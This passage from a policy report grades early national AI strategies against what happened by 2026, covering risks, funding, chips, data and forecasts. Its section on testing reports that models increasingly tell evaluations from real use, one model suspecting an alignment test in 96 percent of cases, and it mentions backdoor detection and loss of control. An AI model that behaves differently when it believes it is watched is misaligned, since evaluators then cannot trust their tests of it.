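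The boldest item was "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. This prediction has proved partly right, which is remarkable for a government document of 2016. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But people still direct that work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, the better one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

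The survey's main remedy has held up less well. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had told a White House workshop that the best protection against unintended results was extensive testing, with a long list of bad outcomes and a specialised test for each. Developers now do much of this, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In one British government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). There was a precedent, since Volkswagen had admitted in 2015 that its cars' software recognised emissions tests. But engineers had written that software to cheat, and in 2016 it would have been hard to foresee from this example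 that a system would learn to recognise tests by itself.

Officials deserve credit here mainly for listening to the right people. The plan's footnotes cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an open letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, spoke at one of the White House workshops. Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

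US agencies quickly funded work on the risks that looked like ordinary security problems. In 2019, Matheny's former agency, IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, started a programme to detect hidden backdoors in AI systems, and DARPA started one to defend AI systems against deception. DARPA had already launched a programme on explainable AI in August 2016. The Villani mission counted 13 projects in it, including one at Oregon State University, where a team of eight received €5.2 million over three years.

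Action on long-term safety took much longer. In 2023, the National Science Foundation announced the first awards in a programme on safe learning systems. The awards totalled $10.9 million, partly from philanthropists, or about 1 percent of the $1.1 billion that the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, seven years after the plan and one year after ChatGPT. It is hard to credit the plan with the institute, although the plan had described much of the institute's work.

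### What witnesses told the Lords

The House of Lords committee left out the fewest risks of the five, probably because it received more than 200 written submissions from outsiders and published many of the concerns they raised.

The American survey expected AI to play a growing role in both cyberattack and cyberdefence, but nearly all its detail was about defence. It described an August 2016 DARPA contest in which programs found and repaired software flaws without human help. *AI in the UK*, the Lords committee's report, also explained attack. It cited evidence on spear phishing, the use of emails written to fool one particular person, from the Future of Humanity Institute, which co-wrote the *Malicious Use* report published the same year. Such emails take a lot of labour, so automating them would let criminals target many more people. NCC Group, a security company, thought it "inevitable"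 that attackers would adopt AI once it made economic sense.

That economic argument has held up. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The centre described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, though not novel. The American council's hope for defence was also sound. It had written that automating expert work might bring strong security at "dramatically lower cost". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Experts had earlier taken 20 person-years to prove one operating-system kernel correct.

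The Lords committee also anticipated fabricated media. On a visit to the BBC, its members saw a program that could copy anybody's voice fairly easily. They warned that AI would soon let people manipulate everyday video and sound "on an industrial scale", without much money or skill. Bengio and colleagues now report AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though nobody has good data on how common these are.

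AI-made content later appeared in election campaigns. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reports that its uses in the American midterm campaign ranged from stand-ins for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, researchers had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it. The committee's worst case, a world in which fake news is the default, has not happened.

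The Charities Aid Foundation, a witness to the Lords committee, came close to describing the chatbot as a source of news. It pointed out that a conversational assistant gives one answer where a search gives many, which could narrow what people see even further. The committee also heard that AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few companies. Six years later, another Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that those companies would capture their regulators, as reported in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

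These warnings led to much less action than they deserved. The committee was "surprised" that the government's interim cyber strategy covered AI's opportunities but none of its risks. It wanted research councils to refuse money to AI researchers who had not considered how others might misuse their work, and it called for urgent research into the use of AI to mislead the public. The House of Lords had created the committee for one inquiry, so the committee ceased to exist on the day it published *AI in the UK*. The government replied ten weeks later, and no Lords committee formally returned to the subject until December 2020. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes.

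### Bias and weapons

Bias was easy to anticipate because journalists and researchers had already documented it. The American survey added a clear account of how bias can arise without any prejudice, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A website trains a model to detect false names, and the model learns that a unique first name is probably invented. This rule is useful for the population as a whole but works badly for a small ethnic group with its own names.

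Some illustrative numbers show how badly. Suppose each first name belongs to one in 5,000 members of a group. In a group of *n* users, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's name is about

*e*^(−*n*/5000)

This is 82 percent for a minority of 1,000 users and practically zero for a majority of 99,000. The model would therefore flag most of the minority as suspicious and almost none of the majority, even though the data represent both groups accurately.

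The council recommended that federal agencies take extra care with AI that makes consequential decisions about people. A White House memorandum of March 2024 was the first to require agencies to follow detailed minimum practices for such systems, including testing and monitoring. The next administration replaced that memorandum with its own version a year later. China's plan does not mention bias.

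The main weapons concern in the Western documents was machines that would select and attack targets with no person involved. A 2012 US directive already required senior officials to approve such weapons before development and again before use. In France, the Villani mission proposed an observatory to track the spread of autonomous weapons. The Lords committee suggested a principle, quoted in Rutland's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people". The committee also asked ministers to align Britain's unusually narrow definition of autonomous weapons with other countries' definitions, but they declined.

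A different danger, people relying too much on a machine's advice, may have come first. The Villani mission described it well, but in its pages on courts and police. A judge finds it easier to follow an algorithm's rating of a prisoner as dangerous than to study the record and release him, because the judge would have to defend going against the advice. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Maven system helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported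 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

### Villani on energy

Of the five, only France treated AI's energy use as a danger, and the Villani mission devoted a chapter to it. The chapter took its forecasts from other sources, including the Shift Project, a French think tank. In these forecasts, digital technology would produce 5 percent of the world's greenhouse gases by 2020, up from 2.5 percent in 2015. It could use 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, or 50 percent in a pessimistic scenario.

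The forecast for emissions was much too high. Five years after the date it was for, the Sustainable AI Coalition (2025) put digital technology at only around 3 percent of emissions and up to 12 percent of electricity. The electricity share would have to grow by about 11 percent a year to reach 20 percent by 2030, and by about 33 percent a year to reach 50 percent.

The mission should have noticed that its figures were inconsistent. It wrote of a tenfold increase in 20 years, but gave growth rates of 8.5 percent a year for digital energy use and 2 percent for electricity as a whole. At those rates, digital use would grow about fivefold (1.085²⁰ ≈ 5.1) and its share about 3.4-fold. The mission also repeated an industry forecast that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the whole world produces. This is impossible, so the forecast is best read as a warning that the trend could not continue.

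These figures cover phones, networks and video as well as AI. According to CESE, France's economic, social and environmental council, most AI systems before generative AI needed about as many resources as other digital uses. The mission expected AI to add to demand before AI's own demand stood out, so it deserves credit for predicting the direction of the change but not its size. Its proposals, a green label for cloud providers and a public tool for comparing digital products, were modest. The Shift Project wants to go much further. Jancovici and Ferreboeuf (2025) called for caps on digital electricity use set 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

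### Copyright, children and biology

The strategies can be faulted for leaving out copyright, because disputes over it were already public. American authors had sued Google for scanning millions of books, and an appeals court ruled for Google in October 2015. Governments mostly saw copyright as an obstacle to research. Hall and Pesenti wanted the right to read published research to include the right to mine it by computer, except where the result was a product that would substitute for the original works. Writers and artists now fear something close to such products, but Hall and Pesenti did not pursue the issue.

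The House of Lords did not treat copyright as a danger in 2018, but its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) has a chapter on it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies was not. When peers debated an AI bill in June 2026, Lord McNally said that the main arguments against the technology companies' optimism came from the creative industries (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

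The danger of chatbots to children is a more interesting omission, because two governments had asked for machines that would respond to people's feelings without considering what might happen if the machines did this well. In the American research plan, the National Science and Technology Council wanted systems with "some degree of emotional intelligence". The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from China's State Council, called for assistants that understand people's need for "emotional interaction".

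Relevant evidence existed before 2016. Microsoft had released Xiaoice, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, in China in 2014, and the *New York Times* reported in July 2015 that millions of young Chinese were exchanging messages with it. The Lords committee came closest to the problem. A professor told it that social media was contributing to eating disorders and other mental illness in children and that more AI would make this worse, but she was not talking about chatbots.

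In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. California passed a law on companion chatbots that October. In January 2026, British ministers were still deciding what to do and urged the media regulator Ofcom to use its existing powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, but only for chatbots that the Online Safety Act covers.

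The early strategies should not be faulted for leaving out biological misuse, because there was little public evidence in 2016 or 2017 that AI could help people develop biological weapons. One of the first vivid warnings came in March 2022 and concerned chemistry. Researchers had reversed the goal of their drug-design software so that it looked for poisons, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

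### How general-purpose models got into European law

The European Commission did more than most governments to act on the risks it named. It promised ethical guidelines in its 2018 policy statement and published them in 2019. In April 2021 it proposed a law, the AI Act, but still designed it around AI as it existed in 2018.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the purpose their provider intended. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or judging who deserves credit, would have to manage risks, document their work and arrange human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would need only a disclosure, and most other uses would face no new duties.

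A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because its developer has no single use in mind. If a small firm turns a large language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for training data it has never seen. The company that trained the model may have no obligations. OpenAI had published GPT-3 eleven months before the proposal, so the Commission had evidence of the problem.

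Member states and the European Parliament spent more than two years on a solution.

- In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed that offering a general-purpose system should not by itself bring it under the law.
- In December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, the member states agreed to extend some high-risk duties to such systems, with the details to come later.
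- In June 2023, the Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", another name for large general-purpose models.
- In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models.
- In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding rules in two tiers, and the Act became law in 2024.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. (Most open models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform other companies, but not from those on copyright and training data.) Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.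 A common approximation is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That would have been about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

The late addition addressed several of the earlier omissions. It covers copyright and requires documentation that includes energy use. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists biological weapons and loss of control among the risks that the largest developers must assess. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

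By contrast, the plan from China's State Council set dates for regulation, with initial AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security due by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and those on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023. They include security assessments for some public services, so China met the first target without passing a general AI law. The plan's references to loss of control are harder to interpret. It calls for international study of "robot alienation", which may mean robots that turn against their makers. Concern about losing control of AI has lasted. After Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI in November 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

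### The grades

Most of these statements are about what may happen, so a hit means that it did happen. The grade for an omission shows whether it counts against the documents.

| Government and date | Claim or omission | First money, rule or office | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2016 | Systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend | Safety research programme, 2023 | Hit |
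| United States, 2016 | Learning after release may produce unpredictable behaviour | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Partial hit: it appeared during training |
| United States, 2016 | Attackers may poison training data | Intelligence research programme, 2019 | Hit |
| United States, 2016 | Systems under evaluation need confinement | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Hit |
| United States, 2016 | Software may eventually improve itself | None specific | Partial hit: people still direct the work |
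| United States, 2016 | AI will serve both cyberattack and defence | DARPA contest, already under way | Hit |
| United States, 2016 | Biased data can lead to biased decisions | Minimum practices for agencies, 2024 | Hit, but an easy one |
| United Kingdom, 2018 (Lords) | Cheap faking of video and sound | Online Safety Act, 2023 | Hit |
| United Kingdom, 2018 (Lords) | AI may automate targeted phishing | None specific | Hit |
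| France, 2018 (borrowed) | Digital technology produces 5% of emissions by 2020 | None specific | Miss, too high |
| France, 2018 (borrowed) | Digital technology could use 20 to 50% of electricity by 2030 | Energy documentation in the EU AI Act, 2024 | Not yet due |
| China, 2017 | Initial AI laws by 2025 (target) | Algorithm rules, 2022 | Hit |
| China, 2017 | More comprehensive AI laws by 2030 (target) | Same | Not yet due |
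| All five documents | Copyright in training data | EU AI Act, 2024 | Counts against them |
| All five documents | Chatbots that harm children | California law, 2025 | Counts against them |
| All five documents | Biological misuse | EU code of practice, 2025 | Does not count: too little evidence then |

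## The resources they thought would decide success

Most of the first strategies held that a country needed more data, researchers, public research money and start-ups. These all mattered, but the companies training the most capable models in 2026 depend even more on chips, data centres, electricity and the capital to pay for them. A government can carry out its whole plan and still fall behind if it misjudges which resource is scarcest.

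### Five assumptions in the American plan

The American research plan of 2016 is the easiest to check, because the National Science and Technology Council put its assumptions in one paragraph. The plan correctly assumed that AI would become more sophisticated and widespread and that its effects on society would grow. Each assumption would get a 1 on Arb's scale of difficulty, because anyone writing a national plan for AI would already have believed it.

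The council was also right that industry would invest more, but it didn't say how much, and the amount turned out to matter a great deal. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is about 670 times the $1.1 billion that the federal government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The comparison is a little unfair because capital spending covers buildings and equipment, some of it unrelated to AI. But companies were already investing far more than the government when the council wrote. Silicon UK's *EU Calls For €20bn Artificial Intelligence Cash Injection* puts private AI investment in 2016 at €18 billion in the United States, €10 billion in Asia and about €3 billion in Europe.

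Officials had partly adjusted by 2019. Rowe's *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy* quotes a passage from the updated plan that calls for the government to keep reviewing its priorities to avoid needlessly duplicating industry's spending.

Demand for experts also grew, as the council had assumed. OpenAI paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million in 2016. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Governments mostly planned to train specialists by the hundred or thousand, but such offers suggest that the scarce experts were the few people who knew how to train very large models. Demand is less certain to keep growing, because AI now does part of this research, as METR found at Anthropic.

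### Would companies pay for long-term research?

The council also assumed that industry would neglect some important research, which follows from a standard argument in economics about public goods. Suppose a research project costs *c* and is worth *V* to everyone together, and the company that pays for it can capture a share *s* of that value. The company will go ahead only if

*s* × *V* > *c*

although society gains whenever *V* is greater than *c*. If a $100 million project is worth $1 billion in total, a company that captures 5 percent gets back $50 million and will not do it. At 30 percent it gets back $300 million and will. Basic research usually has a low *s*, because rivals can read the results.

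The National Science and Technology Council called the federal government "the primary source of funding for long-term, high-risk research initiatives", and the history of deep learning supported its position. The council pointed out that the foundations of deep learning date from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to produce useful results. CIFAR, using partly public money, had supported neural network researchers since 2004, when few companies were interested.

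This was already becoming untrue for AI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015. Both laboratories were trying to build general AI, a risky, long-term goal. Google researchers later introduced the transformer, and two DeepMind researchers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

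The argument failed partly because *s* went up. A company can keep a large model on its own computers and sell access to it, so customers can use the model but not copy it. Companies also began to publish less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data and the hardware used.

The council was wrong about who would pay for the research but partly right about public goods. Companies funded the research and kept much of the knowledge to themselves, and few universities could afford to repeat the work. The United States did not start a pilot scheme to share computing power among researchers until January 2024.

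### What governments pledged and what auditors found

European governments believed that public money would make a large difference, and several specified an amount. The EU's targets were €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year for ten years (European Court of Auditors, 2024). The Commission was to contribute €1.5 billion in the first period and €1 billion a year after that.

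In its summary, the European Court of Auditors called the investment targets vague and outdated because they had not changed since 2018 and nobody had settled what each member state should contribute. The Commission also had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed.

Estimates from the Commission's research centre suggest that the EU met the first target anyway. One *AI Watch* report put investment in 2019 at €7.9 to €9 billion, 39 percent more than in 2018, which implies at least €5.7 billion for 2018. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated €12.7 to €16 billion for 2020, also in *AI Watch*. The low estimates for the three years add up to about €26 billion. But both reports count spending on skills, data, product design and company organisation as investment in AI, and a narrower definition could easily bring the total below €20 billion.

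Even the Commission's own spending is in dispute. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports the auditors' finding that this spending nearly reached €1.5 billion in 2018–2020 but fell €600 million short of €2 billion in 2021–2022, because the Commission's main research programme started late. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in those two years, over twice the auditors' figure. It seems to have counted AI work in projects from every field of research. But it rejected the auditors' request for a better system to tag and track the money, saying this would take too much effort.

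Europe met the target but did not catch up with the United States, because investment there was growing too. The auditors cite estimates that the gap in AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

Germany pledged about €3 billion by 2025, with €500 million available for 2019, as Cotar, Schulz and colleagues (2019) recalled in a question to the government, *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren*. In December 2020 the cabinet raised the total to €5 billion, according to a parliamentary paper from the federal government (Bundesregierung). The government later reported investing €1.54 billion in 2022 and 2023, or €770 million a year, slightly more than the average of €714 million a year that the larger pledge required. But it could clearly assign less than half of the money to the categories that members of parliament had asked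 about, such as start-ups, infrastructure and research.

The German strategy also promised 100 new professorships. About two years later the federal government had filled 28, including posts that the states had created in connection with the federal measures. A later question in the Bundestag dates the hundredth to 6 May 2022, and Regensburger Nachrichten reports that the government has since counted 150. Germany met this target, which is much easier to assess than the spending pledge because it only requires counting posts.

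France's €1.5 billion for AI has been examined most closely. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, compares the funding the state planned for 2018–2022 with what it committed.

| Purpose | Planned, € million | Committed, € million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research, including computing | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
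| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Use of AI in the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state committed 83 percent of the total, though the Cour des comptes warns that officials had great difficulty reconstructing the figures. Oddly, the government spent nothing from the budget line for courses, even though Villani's mission had wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. The research institutes did better, with 150 chairs and some 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but they were so slow to start that the auditors thought their research plans had risked becoming obsolete.

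In November 2021, the government announced a second phase, meant to spread AI through the economy. It cut the phase's budget by a third, to €1.1 billion, and had used only 35 percent of that by the end of June 2025. It also had to move money into generative AI, which the Cour des comptes found officials had not anticipated on the eve of ChatGPT's release.

### Was China's data a decisive advantage?

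China's State Council counted "massive data resources" as part of the country's "unique advantage", along with its technical skills, huge demand and open market, in DigiChina's translation. Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, similarly called data "the raw material for AI" when he announced that EU countries would pool theirs, according to NEWS.am.

This was a sensible view of the AI of 2017. Records from hundreds of millions of phone users are useful for recognising faces or predicting what people will buy, and Chinese companies did become very good at face recognition. But language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which developers in any country can collect. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, more than 40 percent of pages are in English and only about 5 percent are in Chinese.

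Extra data also bring smaller and smaller gains. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that the average penalty a language model receives for its predictions falls with the amount of text *D* roughly in proportion to

*D*^(−0.095)

China has about four times as many people as the United States. If it also had four times as much text, the penalty would be only about 12 percent lower (4^(−0.095) ≈ 0.88), and training a model of the same size on all that text would take four times as many calculations. A country short of chips would therefore gain little from a large advantage in data.

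### Who mentioned computing power

At least seven of the core documents discuss computing power or chips, though they had different uses in mind.

| Document | What the government wanted | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, research plan, 2016 | Better chips for neural networks, and AI to manage supercomputers | AI and science |
| China, State Council, 2017 | AI supercomputing centres, clusters for large-scale training, new chips | Training AI |
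| China, industry ministry, 2017 | Chips for data centres and devices | Training and running AI |
| United Kingdom, Hall-Pesenti review, 2017 | Universities to coordinate their demand for computing | AI research |
| France, Villani report, 2018 | A supercomputer designed for AI | AI research |
| European Union, Coordinated Plan, 2018 | Shared European supercomputers | Mostly science and industry |
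| South Korea, 2019 | A new generation of AI chips | Training and running AI |

A supercomputer built for science may be poor at training AI. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions usually need 64-bit precision, while 16-bit precision suits neural networks. Nvidia's V100 chip is about 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. Supercomputer rankings are based on 64-bit speed, so a country can rank high and still have little capacity to train models.

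The National Science and Technology Council understood why hardware mattered, describing the revival of deep learning as "directly tied" to progress in graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Yet data and the workforce were each among the plan's seven priorities, while hardware had only a few paragraphs under long-term research. There the council discussed designing better chips, including some modelled on the brain, but did not consider that progress might depend on buying enormous numbers of ordinary ones. Governments that wrote later had a clearer warning, since OpenAI published an analysis in May 2018 of how fast the largest training runs were growing.

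France acted on the idea by opening the Jean Zay supercomputer in 2019. It ran at 16 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit. By June 2022 the state had expanded it to 37 petaflops, and the Cour des comptes found that after every expansion, researchers asked for more computing time than was available. That year an international group used 384 of its chips for about four months to train BLOOM, an open language model the size of GPT-3. The project was a success for public computing, but two years later the company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 newer chips.

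Other governments turned to computing power late. Canada's 2017 strategy funded people and institutes, but in 2024 the country announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing. The same year, the European Commission wrote that scale in computing power, data and capital was becoming increasingly important, and it planned with member states to spend €2.1 billion on AI-capable supercomputers, related services and chips.

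### The chips China could not buy

In 2017, the State Council acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in areas including basic theory, algorithms, materials, software, key equipment and "high-end chips". It had reason to worry about chips, because in 2015 the American government had stopped Intel from selling processors for Chinese supercomputers.

No country makes the best AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States can put pressure on companies at several of these steps. In 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, including the Ascend 910, which had just met the Chinese industry ministry's target for speed.

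On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the whole country. Companies now needed a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and for which

TFLOPS × binary digits per number ≥ 4,800

Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, so the controls blocked the kind of chip that developers needed by 2022. The Ascend 910 scores 4,096, and a chip that only met the Chinese ministry's 2020 target would score 2,048, so both are below the limit.

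Nvidia responded by selling China a version of the A100 with slower connections. A year later the United States dropped the connection speed test, so its restrictions covered that version too. It had also restricted the sale of machines for making advanced chips, so Chinese factories could not easily make replacements.

The controls made training harder without preventing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had adapted for China. In January 2025 its R1 model nearly matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the chip bans, not money, were the company's main problem. American policy has wavered. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, whose performance score is more than three times the 2022 limit.

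The State Council deserves credit for naming chips as a weakness five years before the broad export controls. But it did not explain how chip shortages might hold back the rest of its plan, and it listed data as a strength without addressing the hardware needed to process it.

### Electricity and capital

The strategies treated electricity mostly as an environmental matter, as in Villani's chapter on energy. The National Science and Technology Council said that supercomputers consume "vast quantities of energy", but only to suggest that AI could run them more efficiently.

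The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Several companies are building data-centre sites that will each draw a gigawatt or more, and a one-gigawatt site would use that much electricity in 19 hours. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. A year later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

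Capital was the other shortage. European governments hoped for more start-ups, and France got them. The Cour des comptes counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups, which together raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised $6.6 billion in one round that October. Science|Business puts AI venture capital in 2023 at €55 billion in the United States, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU. The number of start-ups in a country is therefore weak evidence that any of them can afford to train a leading model.

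Valentin's written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasts the €109 billion more recently announced for AI in France with the auditors' findings. That is about 70 times the 2018 pledge, but most of it is private money for data centres, and it may not all be invested.

### The grades

| Government and date | Assumption, pledge or omission | Grade | Main reason |
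| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2016 | AI will grow more sophisticated and widespread | Hit | Very easy claim |
| United States, 2016 | AI's effects on society will grow | Hit | Very easy claim |
| United States, 2016 | Industry will invest more | Hit | Right direction, but no figure and no hint of the scale |
| United States, 2016 | Industry will neglect some important research | Hit | Companies share less, and universities lack computing power |
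| United States, 2016 | Demand for experts will grow | Hit | Pay for top researchers rose enormously |
| United States, 2016 | Government is the main funder of long-term, high-risk research | Miss, too high | Companies paid for most of the work on large models |
| China, 2017 | Massive data are part of a unique advantage | Partial hit | Useful for recognition, much less for language models |
| China, 2017 | High-end chips are a weakness | Hit | Export controls from 2022 |
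| European Union, 2018 | €20 billion of investment over 2018–2020 | Hit on a broad definition | At least €26 billion, including skills and data |
| European Union, 2018 | €20 billion a year in the following decade | Not yet due | The decade runs to 2030 |
| Germany, 2018 | €3 billion by 2025, later €5 billion | Cannot be scored | No complete total, though spending in 2022–2023 was on pace |
| Germany, 2018 | 100 new professorships | Hit | Reached in May 2022 |
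| France, 2018 | €1.5 billion by 2022 | Partial hit | €1.27 billion committed |
| Most documents | Electricity as a limit on AI | Does not count against them | Training runs were still small |

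## How governments compared with other forecasters of the time

The governments that failed to foresee general-purpose models may have made the same mistake as nearly everyone else. To find out, we can check what evidence was public when each government wrote and what researchers, companies and trained forecasters predicted from it.

### Five signals between 2017 and 2019

An omission counts only if the evidence was already public. Because officials need time to draft a strategy and get other ministries to agree to it, the last column lists only core documents that appeared at least three months after the signal.

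| Signal | Date | Core documents that came later | Documents with at least three months to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer paper | June 2017 | 15 | All 15 except the plan from China's State Council |
| Malicious Use report | February 2018 | 10 | India, Germany, EU Coordinated Plan, American update of 2019, Singapore, South Korea |
| OpenAI's analysis of training compute | May 2018 | 6 | Germany, EU Coordinated Plan, American update, Singapore, South Korea |
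| BERT | October 2018 | 5 | American update, Singapore, South Korea |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 3 | American update, Singapore, South Korea |

The three American documents of 2016 and the Canadian and Japanese strategies came too early for any of these signals.

The transformer turned out to matter most, but a ministry could hardly have known that in 2017. Google's paper "Attention Is All You Need" presented it mainly as a better and faster way to translate. Even a year later, OpenAI listed the paper among notable results that had needed little computing power. Training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a thousand trillion calculations a second), compared with roughly 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017.

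The Malicious Use report was much easier to understand. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, and 25 co-authors wrote it for policymakers, looking about five years ahead and describing cheaper phishing, faked video and drone attacks. Villani's report came out only five weeks later, so it would be harsh to blame his mission for not using it. The House of Lords committee had less need of the published version because it had taken evidence from some of the same people.

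OpenAI's analysis was the first signal with a number that a budget official could use. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, researchers estimated how much calculation had gone into training well-known AI systems, and found that the largest amounts had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (They first announced 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) If an amount doubles every *d* months, it grows each year by a factor of

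2^(12/*d*)

which is about 11.5 when *d* is 3.4. The total increase was 300,000-fold. At the 18-month doubling often associated with computer chips, it would have been 12-fold.

OpenAI gave reasons to expect the computing power used in the largest training runs to keep growing. Those runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and argued that governments should start addressing safety and malicious use at once.

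OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute would have been a very poor forecast. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied about 550 times as much. Later analyses with more data put the doubling time at around six months, which is still fourfold growth a year. A government that had believed OpenAI in 2018 would have overestimated the rate, but it would still have been right to start buying chips. The European Union's Coordinated Plan, published seven months after OpenAI's estimate, still treated supercomputers mostly as tools for science and industry.

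BERT and GPT-2 were a different kind of evidence because they were working systems. Google's BERT learned by guessing words hidden in ordinary text. With a little extra training for each test, the same network set records on eleven language tests. OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable news stories. It could translate, summarise and answer questions without training for those tasks, though it did most of them badly. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and newspapers around the world covered the decision.

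BERT and GPT-2 both contradicted the American assumption that each narrow problem needed its own solution. The White House missed this in its 2019 update. This omission is the least excusable in the core set, though the early deadline for public comments is a partial excuse. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) gives the deadline as 26 October 2018, about two weeks after BERT appeared and well before GPT-2. But officials published the update in June 2019, four months after GPT-2, and still described recent progress as mainly machine learning for "well-defined tasks".

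### What AI researchers expected in 2016

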